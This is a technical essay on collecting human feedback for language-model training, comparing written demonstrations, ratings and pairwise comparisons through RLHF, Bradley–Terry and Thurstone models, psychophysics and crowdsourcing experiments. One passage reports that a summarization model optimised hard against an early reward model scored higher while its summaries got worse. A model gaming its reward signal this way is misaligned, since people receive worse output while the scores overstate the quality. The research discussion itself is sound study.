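# When Human Pairwise Judgments Beat Human Demonstrations, and When They Fail

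## Three ways to ask people for judgments: demonstrate, rate, compare

Developers of language models first train them to predict text, then train them further on human judgments of what a good answer looks like. People can supply those judgments by writing a good answer, scoring an existing one, or picking the better of two. Picking between two answers is the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. The usual argument for it is that people are good at comparing. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes comparison as "often easier and more reliable than absolute scoring". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) makes a different claim, that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

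The textbook contrasts comparing with scoring, while Lambert contrasts it with writing. Each claim needs its own evidence, because someone may be better at comparing than at scoring and better still at writing.

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used all three kinds of input on the same material to train OpenAI models to summarize novels a passage at a time. Their labelers (the people paid to supply judgments) read a passage of a few hundred words. Sometimes they then wrote a summary of it, which is a demonstration, an example of the desired output produced by a person. Other times they read two summaries written by a model and chose the better one, which is a comparison. While comparing, they also scored the quality of each summary on its own from 1 to 7, which is a rating. The literature also calls ratings absolute, pointwise or cardinal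 judgments, and comparisons pairwise or ordinal ones.

These categories overlap slightly. Many labeling interfaces ask how much better one answer is, on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". The labeler enters a number, as in a rating, but the number describes the pair rather than either answer alone. Lambert notes that developers often keep only which answer won and discard how much better it was. Developers can also turn ratings into comparisons by pairing a highly rated answer with a lower-rated one. They can't turn comparisons into ratings, because a summary that beat another could still deserve either a 6 or a 2.

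### What goes into an answer

Suppose a labeler gives a summary a 4 when it deserves a 5. There are several ways to arrive at that missing point.

Three things besides quality can affect the score a labeler gives a summary. The first is scale use, the way an individual judge maps quality to scores. A severe labeler may give everything a point less than colleagues do, while others are lenient or never leave the middle of the scale. The second is noise, error that varies from judge to judge or from occasion to occasion. A tired labeler may skim a sentence and give a different score than they would have on another day. The third is shared bias, error that the judges have in common. For example, if all the judges prefer long summaries, they may all score a short one too low.

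Noise and shared bias respond very differently to money. If n judges err independently with standard deviation σ, and all of them share a bias b, the expected squared error of their average score is

b² + σ²/n

If each judge's error has independent noise with a standard deviation of one point and a shared bias of half a point, a single judge has an expected squared error of 1.25. Averaging sixteen judges reduces it to 0.31, and averaging a million reduces it to about 0.25. Adding more judges can't bring it below 0.25, because averaging doesn't remove a bias they all share.

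Length is the standard example of a shared bias in this field. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which human and automated judges favored longer outputs. It finds the same preference in a task where the whole output was one to five emojis, and length explained almost all of the apparent difference in quality between systems. The bias isn't inevitable, though. Wu and colleagues told labelers to judge which summary made better use of its length, and they report that length then had an insignificant effect on judged quality.

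### Judges can agree and all be wrong

Reliability is how consistently repeated or independent judgments give the same result. Validity is how well the result measures what it is meant to measure. The two can differ greatly. In an invented example, three judges rate three summaries of the same passage from 1 to 7. All three prefer longer summaries, but some rate more harshly than others.

| Summary | True quality | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
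|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 words | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 90 words | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 120 words | 3 | 7 | 6 | 4 |

Any two judges' scores have a correlation of 1, and each judge's scores have a correlation of −1 with the truth, so all three ranked the summaries exactly backwards. Asking them to compare summaries would have removed the differences in severity, since judge 3 is equally harsh on both summaries in a pair. But all three would still have picked the 120-word summary every time.

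Correlation also hides differences in severity. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to the statistics of annotator agreement, James (2026) warns that two annotators' scores can correlate perfectly even when one annotator always scores a fixed amount higher than the other. A stricter statistic for category labels is Cohen's kappa, (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the share of items on which two judges agree and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Even so, James treats agreement as a context-dependent indicator of reliability, not as a measure of annotation quality.

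Real data can show a milder version of the same thing. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), two people scored whether pairs of database entries referred to the same thing, and the researchers knew the right answers. The two people agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.902). They scored all of the matching pairs correctly, but only 82.7% of the non-matching ones. If they had erred independently at that rate, they would have disagreed on more than a quarter of the non-matching pairs, and a kappa above 0.9 would have been unlikely. So they probably made mostly the same mistakes. The paper reasonably treats the overall accuracy of 91.3% as a sign that the annotations are valid, but a reader who saw only the kappa would have expected higher accuracy.

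Validity also depends on what you wanted to measure. Wu and colleagues describe a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which a man asks for a character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes it clear that he means for a dance. Their model had only the passage, and wrote that he was asking for her hand in marriage. Labelers who saw only that passage might all have preferred the marriage version. Their answers would be defensible as judgments of how well the summary fits the passage, but wrong as judgments of how well it fits the book.

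### From wins and losses to numbers

A comparison yields a winner, and training usually needs a number. The bridge is a statistical model that assigns each item a latent quality: an unobserved number, chosen because it best explains the answers people gave. The most common such model is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, a close relative of one that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927. If summaries A and B have latent qualities qA and qB, then

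P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(qA − qB)))

With qA = 2 and qB = 1, the difference is 1 and A should win about 73% of the time. If the qualities are equal, A should win 50% of the time. In practice, people supply the wins and losses, and a computer searches for the qualities that make those results most probable.

The formula depends only on the difference between qA and qB, so adding 10 to both changes nothing, and you can't tell from a set of comparisons whether all the summaries are excellent or all are terrible. The zero point therefore has to be set by convention. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier OpenAI project on summarizing Reddit posts, set it so that the human-written summaries in its dataset averaged zero.

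The other property is that latent quality explains the judges' answers regardless of why they gave them. If the comparisons come from the three judges above who prefer longer summaries, the 120-word summary will come out with the highest latent quality, because the mathematics provides no way to distinguish a shared bias from real merit.

### How the answers enter training

The developers use demonstrations in supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the labeler. They give the model a passage together with the labeler's summary, and adjust the model to assign a higher probability to each successive word of that summary.

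Comparisons usually take a longer route, which researchers had tried on video games and simulated robots before they applied it to text. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, lay out the steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and people compare them in pairs.
2. The developers train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. For each comparison, the training penalty is −ln P(winner beats loser), with P taken from the Bradley–Terry formula. If the reward model scores the winner 2 and the loser 1, the penalty is 0.31. If it has them the wrong way round, the penalty is 1.31.
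3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. A further penalty keeps it from drifting too far from where it started.

Xiao and Zhu point out that the reward model in this design learns from people's pairwise comparisons, but in the last step it scores each answer alone, which is very like rating it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model itself to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. A reward model can also learn from ratings, by predicting the human score directly.

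Demonstrations and comparisons usually complement each other in training. Both OpenAI summarization projects started with a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries and then added comparisons, so both kinds of data shaped the final models. According to Lambert, answers written by stronger models have since largely replaced human-written ones in supervised fine-tuning, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems, while leading developers still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

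### Five meanings of "better"

The claim that comparison is better can mean five different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others: each answer contains less error, each answer takes less time, judges agree more, the answers are closer to the truth, or a model trained on them is better.

The claim of less error per answer is about a single judgment, and it's harder to test than it sounds. Being off by one point on a seven-point scale is a different kind of mistake from choosing the wrong summary from a pair, so a fair test has to convert both into a common unit first.

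Wu and colleagues estimated that a labeler needs 2.5 minutes to read a passage, then 4 minutes to write a summary or 1.5 minutes to compare two, for a total of 6.5 minutes per demonstration and 4 per comparison. When labelers made three comparisons per passage, so that they read it once for all three, the measured time was 1.8 minutes per comparison. These times don't measure accuracy, since a labeler could work even faster by always picking the longer summary.

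Stiennon and colleagues report that labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. Comparing these figures with raw agreement on ratings would be misleading, because two people choosing at random between two summaries agree half the time, while two people picking random scores from 1 to 7 agree only one time in seven.

Shared bias moves judgments away from the truth, as in the table of three judges. Even without bias, a labeler can correctly pick the better of two wrong answers. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative.

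The quality of the trained model depends on more than the quality of the answers. Stiennon and colleagues trained their language model increasingly hard to score well on an early version of their reward model. The summaries improved at first and then got worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) proves, for a simplified mathematical model of training, that even unlimited error-free comparisons can leave a model well short of the best one available. But noisy comparisons can still train a good model if there are enough of them, because the noise averages out.

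There is also much more research on comparisons against ratings than on comparisons against demonstrations, partly because ratings and comparisons both measure things that already exist, so anyone with a stack of essays or photographs can try both. A demonstration is a new piece of work, and testing whether demonstrations or comparisons make better training material requires paying for both and training a model on each. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that their data collection was too expensive for them to gather an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations as a baseline. Wu and colleagues ran that test a year later, with the same labelers producing both kinds of data, though only for summaries of short passages and with a model of six billion parameters.

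## How comparison removes differences in scale use

Differences in severity among the three judges distorted the scores in the table, but would not have affected comparisons. Thurstone's 1927 model expresses this idea mathematically, though the model alone does not establish whether people are better at comparing than at rating.

### Thurstone's model

Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) begins with the fact that people are inconsistent. Someone who compares the same two samples of handwriting on two occasions may choose differently each time. Thurstone's explanation was that a sample evokes a slightly different impression of quality each time a person looks at it. The model then works as follows:

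1. Over many viewings, the impressions of item A form a bell curve (a normal distribution) centered on its latent quality qA, with standard deviation σA. Item B has its own curve, centered on qB.
2. On a given occasion the judge has one impression of each item and reports whichever is higher.
3. The difference between the two impressions also follows a bell curve, with mean qA − qB and variance σA² + σB² − 2rσAσB. Here r is the correlation between the errors in the two impressions. Item A wins whenever the difference is above zero.

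If every pair had its own r, there would always be more unknowns than observations to solve for them. Thurstone therefore described five cases with increasingly strong assumptions. Case V, the simplest, assumes that all items have the same σ and that the errors are independent, so that r = 0. The variance of the difference is then 2σ², and

P(A beats B) = Φ((qA − qB)/(σ√2))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the qualities differ by 1 and σ is 1, A wins 76% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula, which uses a slightly different curve, gives 73% for the same gap. Thurstone warned that the assumption of equal variances "should not be made without experimental test".

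The law turns choices into numbers, but it doesn't show that people compare more accurately than they rate. If the judge recorded both impressions as ratings on a very fine scale, the better item would get the higher rating exactly as often as the judge would have picked it, because both answers come from the same two impressions. The ratings would also preserve the size of the difference. Comparison can be more accurate only if people introduce errors when they turn an impression into a number.

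### Naming one tone at a time

People make mistakes when they have to number simple sights and sounds one at a time, at least when there are more than a few to tell apart. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, reviewed experiments that tested this. In one, Irwin Pollack played tones of different pitch, asked listeners to identify each by number, and told them the right number after each answer. They made no mistakes with two or three tones, few with four, and many with five or more.

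Miller measured performance in bits. One bit is enough to decide between two equally likely options, two bits among four, and three among eight. However many tones Pollack used, his listeners never conveyed much more than 2.5 bits, which is like identifying six tones perfectly. The equivalent was about five levels for loudness, four for saltiness, and ten to fifteen for the position of a pointer on a line. The average across all the dimensions Miller listed was about 6.5. He remarked that psychologists had long used seven-point rating scales on the hunch that finer scales added little.

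Poor hearing doesn't explain the limit. Pollack varied the range of frequencies by a factor of about 20, and performance hardly changed. Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005), in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, point out that people can tell two neighboring stimuli apart almost perfectly when those are the only two in the set, but confuse them in a larger set. The numbers people assign to magnitudes typically vary about a hundred times as much as their discriminations between the same stimuli.

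Stewart and colleagues think this happens because people identify things by comparing them. In their relative judgment model, a listener has no usable memory of what tone 6 sounds like. She notices that the new tone is a bit higher than the last one, recalls that the last one was number 4, and adds her estimate of the difference. The direction is easy to judge, and people got it wrong on only 1.2% of responses in one of their experiments. In the model, the errors come from converting the difference into a number of steps, and from traces of earlier differences that bias the estimate. This would explain why people's answers lean toward the previous stimulus and, more weakly, away from the ones before it.

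An earlier experiment by Stewart and Chater supports the model. They asked people to identify eight levels of loudness, and played each sound at random as either a pure tone or a hiss. When the type of sound changed, the previous sound influenced the answer less. Accuracy also fell, whereas it should have risen if people were judging each sound on its own and the previous one merely biased them.

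Guest, Adelman and Kent disagree in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*. They showed people lines of eight different lengths, one at a time, and asked for the size of the jump from the previous line. People were bad at this, and their errors followed a different pattern from those they made when naming the lines. The researchers conclude that people more likely match each line against remembered examples. Even Stewart and colleagues cite evidence that some memory for absolute loudness lasts at least a day. I would therefore not rely much on the relative judgment model, but the gap it tries to explain is well established.

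It is less clear how far the gap extends to written work. Miller confined his limit to things that vary in only one respect. People can recognize hundreds of faces, and listeners who judged six properties of a sound at once conveyed 7.2 bits, enough to distinguish about 150 categories. Summaries also differ in many respects, although an overall score from 1 to 7 combines them into a single scale. Researchers on exam marking disagree about whether this psychology justifies comparing essays.

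### The forced-choice advantage

Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1950s, quantifies the benefit of choosing between two things. In the standard model, described in Landy's *Signal Detection Theory*, a listener must say whether a recording contains a faint tone. The strength of the evidence varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 when there is no tone and d′ ("d-prime") when there is one. The listener says yes whenever the evidence exceeds some criterion.

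If half the recordings contain a tone, the best criterion is halfway between the two means, and the listener is right with probability Φ(d′/2). At d′ = 1 that is 69%.

In two-alternative forced choice, the listener hears two recordings, exactly one of which contains the tone, and chooses which one it is. The difference in evidence between the recordings has mean d′ and standard deviation √2, so the listener is right with probability Φ(d′/√2), or 76% at d′ = 1. To be right as often on the yes/no task, the listener would need a d′ of 1.41, √2 times as large.

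This √2 advantage comes from having a second observation, since the forced-choice listener hears two recordings and the yes/no listener hears only one. If the yes/no listener heard the same recording twice, with independent noise each time, and averaged the two impressions, that listener would also be right 76% of the time.

A more useful benefit is that forced choice needs no criterion. The 69% holds only if the listener sets the criterion in exactly the right place. A cautious listener who sets it at 1.5 instead of 0.5 would detect only 31% of the tones and correctly reject 93% of the recordings without a tone, for an average of 62%. In the model, the same listener's forced choices would still be 76% correct.

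Judges outside the laboratory have criteria too. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, report that radiologists in the 1940s were disturbed to find that colleagues classified the same X-ray differently, partly because some needed more evidence than others before calling an image abnormal.

### The same arithmetic with ratings

Suppose a rating is the sum of three things:

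rating = quality + the judge's offset + noise

The offset is how lenient or severe a judge is, and it is the same for everything that judge scores. Suppose summary A is half a point better than summary B, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the offsets have a standard deviation of 1 across judges.

If one judge rates A and another rates B, each rating contributes a noise variance of 0.25 and an offset variance of 1. The difference between the ratings therefore has a variance of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.58. The better summary gets the higher rating with probability Φ(0.5/1.58), or about 62%.

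If one judge compares the two summaries directly, the same offset applies to both and cancels out. Only the noise remains, with a variance of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71. The judge picks the better summary with probability Φ(0.5/0.71), or about 76%. To do as well with ratings from separate judges, you would need five judges for each summary, or ten ratings instead of one comparison.

Thurstone's full formula allows for this. He noted that a person in a generous mood sees more merit than usual in both samples of handwriting, which makes r positive. A judge who is always generous has the same effect. In the example, each impression has a variance of 1.25, of which 1 is common to both summaries, so r is 0.8 and the formula again gives 76%.

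Comparison also removes the effects of habits more complicated than severity. One judge may use only the middle of the scale, while another gives a 7 only to exceptional summaries. As long as neither gives a lower score to a summary that seems better, these habits don't affect which summary they choose.

The example assumes that rating and comparing are equally noisy. If turning an impression into a number adds noise, as it does with tones, comparison would have a larger advantage. Crowdsourcing experiments have measured noise in both kinds of answer.

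### What comparison leaves in

Comparisons introduce a bias that single ratings don't have, since one item has to come first or sit on the left. Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney (2008), in *Bias and sensitivity in two-interval forced choice procedures*, re-analyzed seventeen experiments, from three laboratories, in which people chose between two successive intervals. They found little evidence that the procedure is unbiased or that it leaves people's sensitivity unchanged. Their own experiment also contradicted the predicted √2 advantage. *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* (2011), another re-analysis of published data, describes order effects as strong and prevalent. Real observers may therefore do worse than the 76% that the simplest model predicts.

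Randomizing the order helps only partly. Suppose judges in the summary example favor whichever summary they read first by half a point. When the better summary comes first, they pick it 92% of the time. When it comes second, the bias offsets the difference in quality and they pick it 50% of the time. Random order stops the bias from favoring any particular summary, but judges pick the better one only 71% of the time on average, compared with 76% without the bias. Showing every pair in both orders would let the developers detect the bias, but would require twice as many judgments.

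Thurstone observed that an unusually fine sample may also make its neighbor look worse, which pushes r below zero and makes the choice noisier. He expected this effect to be small for complicated things like handwriting and larger for weights and shades of gray.

Comparison doesn't remove real disagreement about what makes a summary good, either. Suppose 60% of judges care most about brevity and always pick summary A, while 40% care most about completeness and always pick B. Case V would turn that 60% into a quality gap of 0.36σ, as though every judge found the two summaries nearly equal and sometimes picked the worse one by mistake. Thurstone recognized this problem. When he extended the law from one observer to a group, he assumed that prejudices about particular features don't split the group. Asking each judge the same question repeatedly would reveal the split, because each would keep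 giving the same answer.

### When ratings catch up

The 14 points between 62% and 76% come entirely from having different judges rate the two summaries. Other ways of collecting ratings recover some or all of them:

| Source of the ordering | Better summary comes out ahead |
|---|---|
| Two judges rate one summary each | 62% |
| The same, with shared anchors that halve the spread of offsets | 69% |
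| One judge rates both in whole points, and a coin toss settles ties | 70% |
| Two judges rate one each, after correction using 20 other ratings per judge | 74% |
| One judge rates both on a fine scale | 76% |
| One judge compares the two | 76% |

When one judge rates both summaries, the offset cancels as it does in a comparison. Ratings can still lose resolution, because about 40% of these pairs would tie if the judge rated in whole points.

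In *Why rate when you could compare?*, Clark, Howard and colleagues (2018) showed people photographs of 82 men and asked how strong each one looked. Every participant rated all the photographs on a seven-point scale and also judged 82 pairs. The average ratings and the scores from comparisons had a correlation above 0.95. Because everyone rated every photograph, a severe participant lowered all the averages equally and didn't change their order.

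Comparisons did save effort in that study. People answered them faster, and comparisons from half the participants gave results very similar to ratings from all of them. But each participant saw every photograph twice while comparing and only once while rating, so the comparisons from half the participants involved as many viewings as the ratings from all of them.

Few projects can have every judge rate every item, but most can estimate each judge's offset from how far the judge's average lies above or below everyone else's. This requires assigning items at random, since otherwise a judge who received a weak batch would look severe. If the quality of the summaries has a standard deviation of 1, twenty ratings per judge give an offset with a standard error of about a quarter of a point, which produces the 74% in the table. The correction also assumes that the offset stays constant. If scores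 lean toward the previous item, as they do when people rate tones, a judge's severity changes from one summary to the next, and a single correction can't remove the differences.

Shared anchors reduce the offsets before anyone gives a score. Labelers might study agreed examples of a 2, a 4 and a 6, then place each new summary among them. Each rating is then partly a comparison with reference points that all labelers share. The anchors can themselves come from comparisons. Thurstone notes that Edward Thorndike had used the Case V method to build his scale of handwriting samples.

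In detection experiments, yes/no tasks can be a better option than the usual forced choice if the analysis corrects for each observer's criterion, meaning how readily they say yes. Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, estimated each observer's criterion along with their threshold, the faintest signal they could reliably detect. The two tasks then gave nearly identical thresholds. About 25 yes/no trials gave a reasonably precise estimate. Forced choice needed more trials, partly because an observer who detects nothing still guesses right half the time.

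## Less noise per answer against less information per answer

The example with two summaries assumed that people compare and rate with equal noise. Comparing may be less noisy, but picking A or B gives at most one bit of information, while a score from 0 to 100 could give up to 6.7. People don't come close to 6.7 bits, but they can give more than one (Miller's listeners managed about 2.5 with tones). So comparisons have to be less noisy than ratings, or cheaper, to be worth collecting.

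### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) measured the noise in workers' answers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* They ran seven tasks with 100 workers each, and randomly assigned each worker to a rating or comparison version. In the rating version, workers typed a number for each item, such as a person's age or the distance between two American cities. In the comparison version, they saw the items in pairs and picked the one they thought had the larger number.

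To score both versions the same way, the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons. If a worker guessed 1,200 miles for one pair of cities and 900 for the next, they counted that as picking the first pair. A tie counted as half an error. Advertising taglines and search results have no right answers, so for those two tasks "error" means the share of answers that disagreed with one another.

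| Task | Error in 2014 paper, comparing / rating | Revised error, comparing / rating | Revised median time, comparing / rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% / 18% | 6% / 17% | 98 s / 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% / 17% | 13% / 17% | 31 s / 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% / 46% | 17% / 20% | 84 s / 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a paragraph | 40% / 46% | 40% / 42% | 316 s / 525 s |
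| Pitch of piano notes | 20% / 31% | 20% / 29% | 66 s / 134 s |
| Quality of taglines | 29% / 31% | 44% / 42% | 251 s / 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% / 27% | 31% / 35% | 105 s / 185 s |

The largest gap in the 2014 paper, 17% against 46% for distances, shrank in later versions. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, an extended version by Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), changed the 46% to 20% and put ratings slightly ahead on taglines. It also changed two of the times, which the 2014 paper had given as 305 seconds for rating distances and 144 for comparing spelling. The final journal version, Shah and colleagues (2016), kept the revised numbers, and those are the ones to use. They still favor comparing on six of the seven tasks, but by 2 to 11 percentage points instead of up to 29.

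Workers also finished the comparison version in 27% to 56% less time. These times are for a whole task, not a single answer.

Each converted comparison used two answers from the same worker, which cancelled out that worker's severity, so severity can't explain the remaining difference. One possible cause is the extra noise from turning an impression into a number, as in the experiments with tones.

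### Why ratings don't win automatically

The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, guarantees that no computation on data can add information about the thing you want to estimate. Comparisons computed from ratings, as the researchers' were, therefore can't contain more of that information than the ratings do. This might suggest that ratings must be at least as good as comparisons.

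But the theorem covers only comparisons computed from those same ratings. When a worker points to the bigger of two circles, the choice is a new measurement with its own noise, which may be smaller than the noise in the ratings. The worker hasn't necessarily estimated two areas and subtracted one from the other.

The theorem does apply when you already have scores and keep only their order. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) proves that scores can beat the rankings derived from them even if every reviewer distorts the scale in an arbitrary, unknown way. That is a good reason to keep existing scores, but it doesn't settle whether to ask for scores or fresh comparisons.

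Real rating scales also round scores and produce ties. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) shows that this rounding makes rating inefficient even when judges make no errors, and that a fine-grained ranking takes fewer comparisons than ratings.

### Recovering the true values from five workers

A lower error per answer doesn't guarantee better final estimates, because each comparison contains less information than a rating. Shah and colleagues therefore tried to recover the true values for three of the tasks. They drew five workers at random from each version, fitted Thurstone's model to the comparisons and averaged the ratings, then repeated this 100 times. They rescaled the true and estimated values to run from −1 to 1 before measuring the squared error per item.

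| Task | Squared error, comparing / rating | Pairs in the right order, comparing / rating |
|---|---|---|
| Distances | 0.168 / 0.330 | 77% / 54% |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 / 0.350 | 64% / 56% |
| Piano notes | 0.444 / 0.508 | 76% / 65% |

The last column converts Kendall's tau, a measure of rank agreement, into a share of pairs, ignoring ties. Comparisons gave the better order on all three tasks. They also gave a much smaller squared error on distances. Ratings were slightly ahead on spelling, but the difference of 0.008 is much smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was 0.122 for comparisons and 0.207 for ratings.

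The distance result is suspicious, though. According to the revised error rates, a single worker's ratings put 80% of consecutive pairs in the right order. Averaging five such workers should normally do better, but it got only 54% right, barely above chance. One worker who typed extremely large distances could have distorted the average. But 54% is also exactly what the discarded error rate of 46% would imply, and the researchers revised that rate without changing the reconstruction results, so the same mistake may still affect them.

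Stretching everything to the same range also helped comparisons, because the test then gave no credit for getting actual distances right. Someone who correctly says that two cities are 1,500 miles apart has supplied a fact that no set of comparisons contains.

### What the minimax theorem settles

Shah and colleagues also approached the question mathematically. They asked for the minimax risk, which is the expected squared error of the best possible estimation method in the worst case. Suppose there are d items and n answers, spread evenly. A rating has noise with standard deviation σc, a comparison has noise with standard deviation σ, and no item's quality is further than B from the average. For large enough n, the risk per item is

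ratings: σc² · d/n

comparisons: between 0.0008κ · σ² · d/n and (5/κ²) · σ² · d/n, where κ = Φ(2B/σ)(1 − Φ(2B/σ))

Both risks scale with d/n, the number of items divided by the number of answers, so in either format doubling the answers halves the error and doubling the items doubles it. A large number of answers therefore doesn't favor ratings merely because each rating holds more information. In these bounds, the better format depends on the two noise levels and on how far apart the items are.

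You can't use the theorem to choose a format in practice, because its bounds are too far apart. If the best and worst items can differ by one unit of comparison noise, the upper bound is about 2.6 million times the lower one. In the later versions of the paper, the researchers acknowledge that they would need tighter constants to find the exact boundary. For specific cases, a more direct calculation gives a usable answer.

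### Information falls as the gap grows

Suppose you want to know how much better one summary is than another. Call the gap g. Under Thurstone's model, the better summary wins with probability p = Φ(g/σ). A comparison helps you estimate g only because p changes when g does, so its information depends on two things:

1. The slope of p, which is φ(g/σ)/σ, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve.
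2. The random scatter of a single win or loss, which has variance p(1 − p).

The information is the slope squared divided by the variance. If a judge could instead report the difference as a number, with the same noise, the information would be 1/σ². A comparison therefore keeps this fraction of it:

φ(g/σ)² / (p(1 − p))

Kipnis and Duchi (2019), in *Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements*, study the same formula for sensors that can transmit only one bit per observation.

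| Gap, in units of σ | Better item wins | Information kept | Comparisons needed to match 100 numerical differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 64% | 157 |
| 1 | 84% | 44% | 228 |
| 2 | 98% | 13% | about 760 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1.5% | about 6,900 |

The maximum is 2/π, or about 64%, when the items are equally good, so reducing a number to a single bit can lose as little as 36% of the information. When the gap is three noise units, 100 comparisons will usually produce 100 wins for the better summary. A gap of five would usually produce the same result, so you learn very little about the size of the gap from the comparisons.

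One comparison is nearly always enough to learn which of two summaries is better, but not how much better it is. That missing information matters when you need distances between items, as you do for a reward model, and much less when you only need their order.

Asking how strongly the judge prefers the winner can recover some of the lost information. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), labelers also put a value on the difference, and reported taking roughly 6–10% longer per sample. If people could judge the size of the difference without adding noise, each answer would be worth at least 1.57 plain comparisons. The experiments with tones suggest that they would add some noise.

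### How much less noisy must a comparison be?

Take two summaries of nearly equal quality and a budget of n answers. You could collect n/2 ratings of each summary, and the estimated difference would have a variance of 4σc²/n. Or you could collect n comparisons, which gives (π/2)σ²/n. Comparisons win if

σ² < (8/π)σc²

So the noise variance of a comparison can be up to about 2.5 times that of one rating.

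But a judge has to read two summaries to compare them and only one to rate it. If the number of readings is fixed at n, judges can give n ratings or n/2 comparisons, and the limit drops to about 1.3.

These limits apply when there are only two summaries. With more, ratings become more attractive, because one rating of a summary helps to place it against all the others, while a comparison tells you directly about just one pair. If every pair gets the same number of comparisons, the per-answer limit for d nearly equal items is (4/π) · d/(d − 1):

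| Number of items | Limit on σ²/σc² per answer | Limit per item read |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Many | 1.3 | 0.64 |

If a judge compares two items by forming independent impressions of them, each as noisy as a rating, the ratio is 2. Comparisons would then do better than ratings per answer with two items, but worse in every other cell of the table. For comparisons to do better in more cells, comparing two items has to be more accurate than subtracting one rating from another.

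The Mechanical Turk experiments suggest that the ratio is below 2. If you treat all pairs in a task as equally far apart, the revised error rates imply ratios of roughly 0.75 for circles, 0.9 for piano notes, 1.3 for spelling, 1.4 for ages and 1.6 for distances. These estimates are crude because the real gaps varied. Shah and colleagues draw the same conclusion in the journal version, where they write it as σ < √2σc. In 2015 they had inferred that σ < σc, which the data don't support for every task.

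Differences in severity between judges can matter more than any of this. In the earlier example, with a new judge for every rating, σc² is 1.25 and σ² is 0.5, so the ratio is 0.4 and comparisons win throughout the table. If one judge rates everything, the ratio goes back to 2.

Larger gaps between items favor ratings. The per-answer limit falls from 2.5 to about 1.75 when two items are one noise unit apart, and to about 0.5 when they are two units apart.

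### Counting the cost in minutes

Developers pay for labelers' time, so time is a better unit of cost than answers or readings. A second summary adds little work when the labeler must first read the long passage being summarized, as in Wu and colleagues' project, but a second item may almost double the work when the items themselves are long.

In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the median comparison took 1.92 minutes, while scoring with a rubric (a written list of criteria) took 4.73. But *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no significant time advantage for comparisons over ratings among its eight participants. A rating took about ten seconds, much of it spent reading the caption. Rubrics are slower than a single overall score because they require many small decisions, so the saving in *JudgmentBench* shouldn't be expected when the alternative is one number from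 1 to 7.

With many items and small gaps, comparisons beat ratings per minute when the ratio is below about 1.3 times the time for a rating divided by the time for a comparison. That limit is about 2.5 if a comparison takes half as long as a rating, and 0.64 if it takes twice as long.

### Which pairs to compare

Ratings can be collected in any order, but what you can learn from comparisons depends on which items are compared. In a comparison graph, each item is a dot, and a line joins any two items that someone has compared. If the graph splits into two unconnected pieces, you can rank the items within each piece but can't tell whether one group is better than the other. Shah and colleagues had to leave the photographs out of their reconstruction test for this reason.

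A weak link is nearly as bad. Suppose you have 100 summaries in two groups of 50, and you compare every pair within each group but only one pair across them. With ten comparisons for each of these 2,451 pairs, you collect 24,510 answers. Under the model, the error in each summary's position within its group is about 0.06 noise units, provided that the gaps are small. But the difference between the groups is estimated from only ten answers, with an error of about 0.4 units. If you spread the same number of comparisons over all 4,950 possible pairs, about 12,400 of them would link the two groups.

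In 2015, Shah and colleagues worked out how the error grows for several comparison designs. When every item is compared with every other, the total squared error grows as d²/n. For two clusters with a single link, or a chain in which each item is compared only with its neighbors, it grows at least as fast as d³/n in the worst case. They also tried five designs on Mechanical Turk, with 140 workers for each of three tasks. The complete design did best and the chain did worst.

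You can get the same d²/n without comparing every pair by using an expander, a graph in which each item has only a few partners but no large group is poorly connected to the rest. With eight partners each, 100 summaries need only 400 distinct pairs. Comparing every item with one common reference also achieves d²/n, but the constant depends on the gaps in quality. If the reference is mediocre, the best summaries will beat it almost every time, so you will learn little about how good they are.

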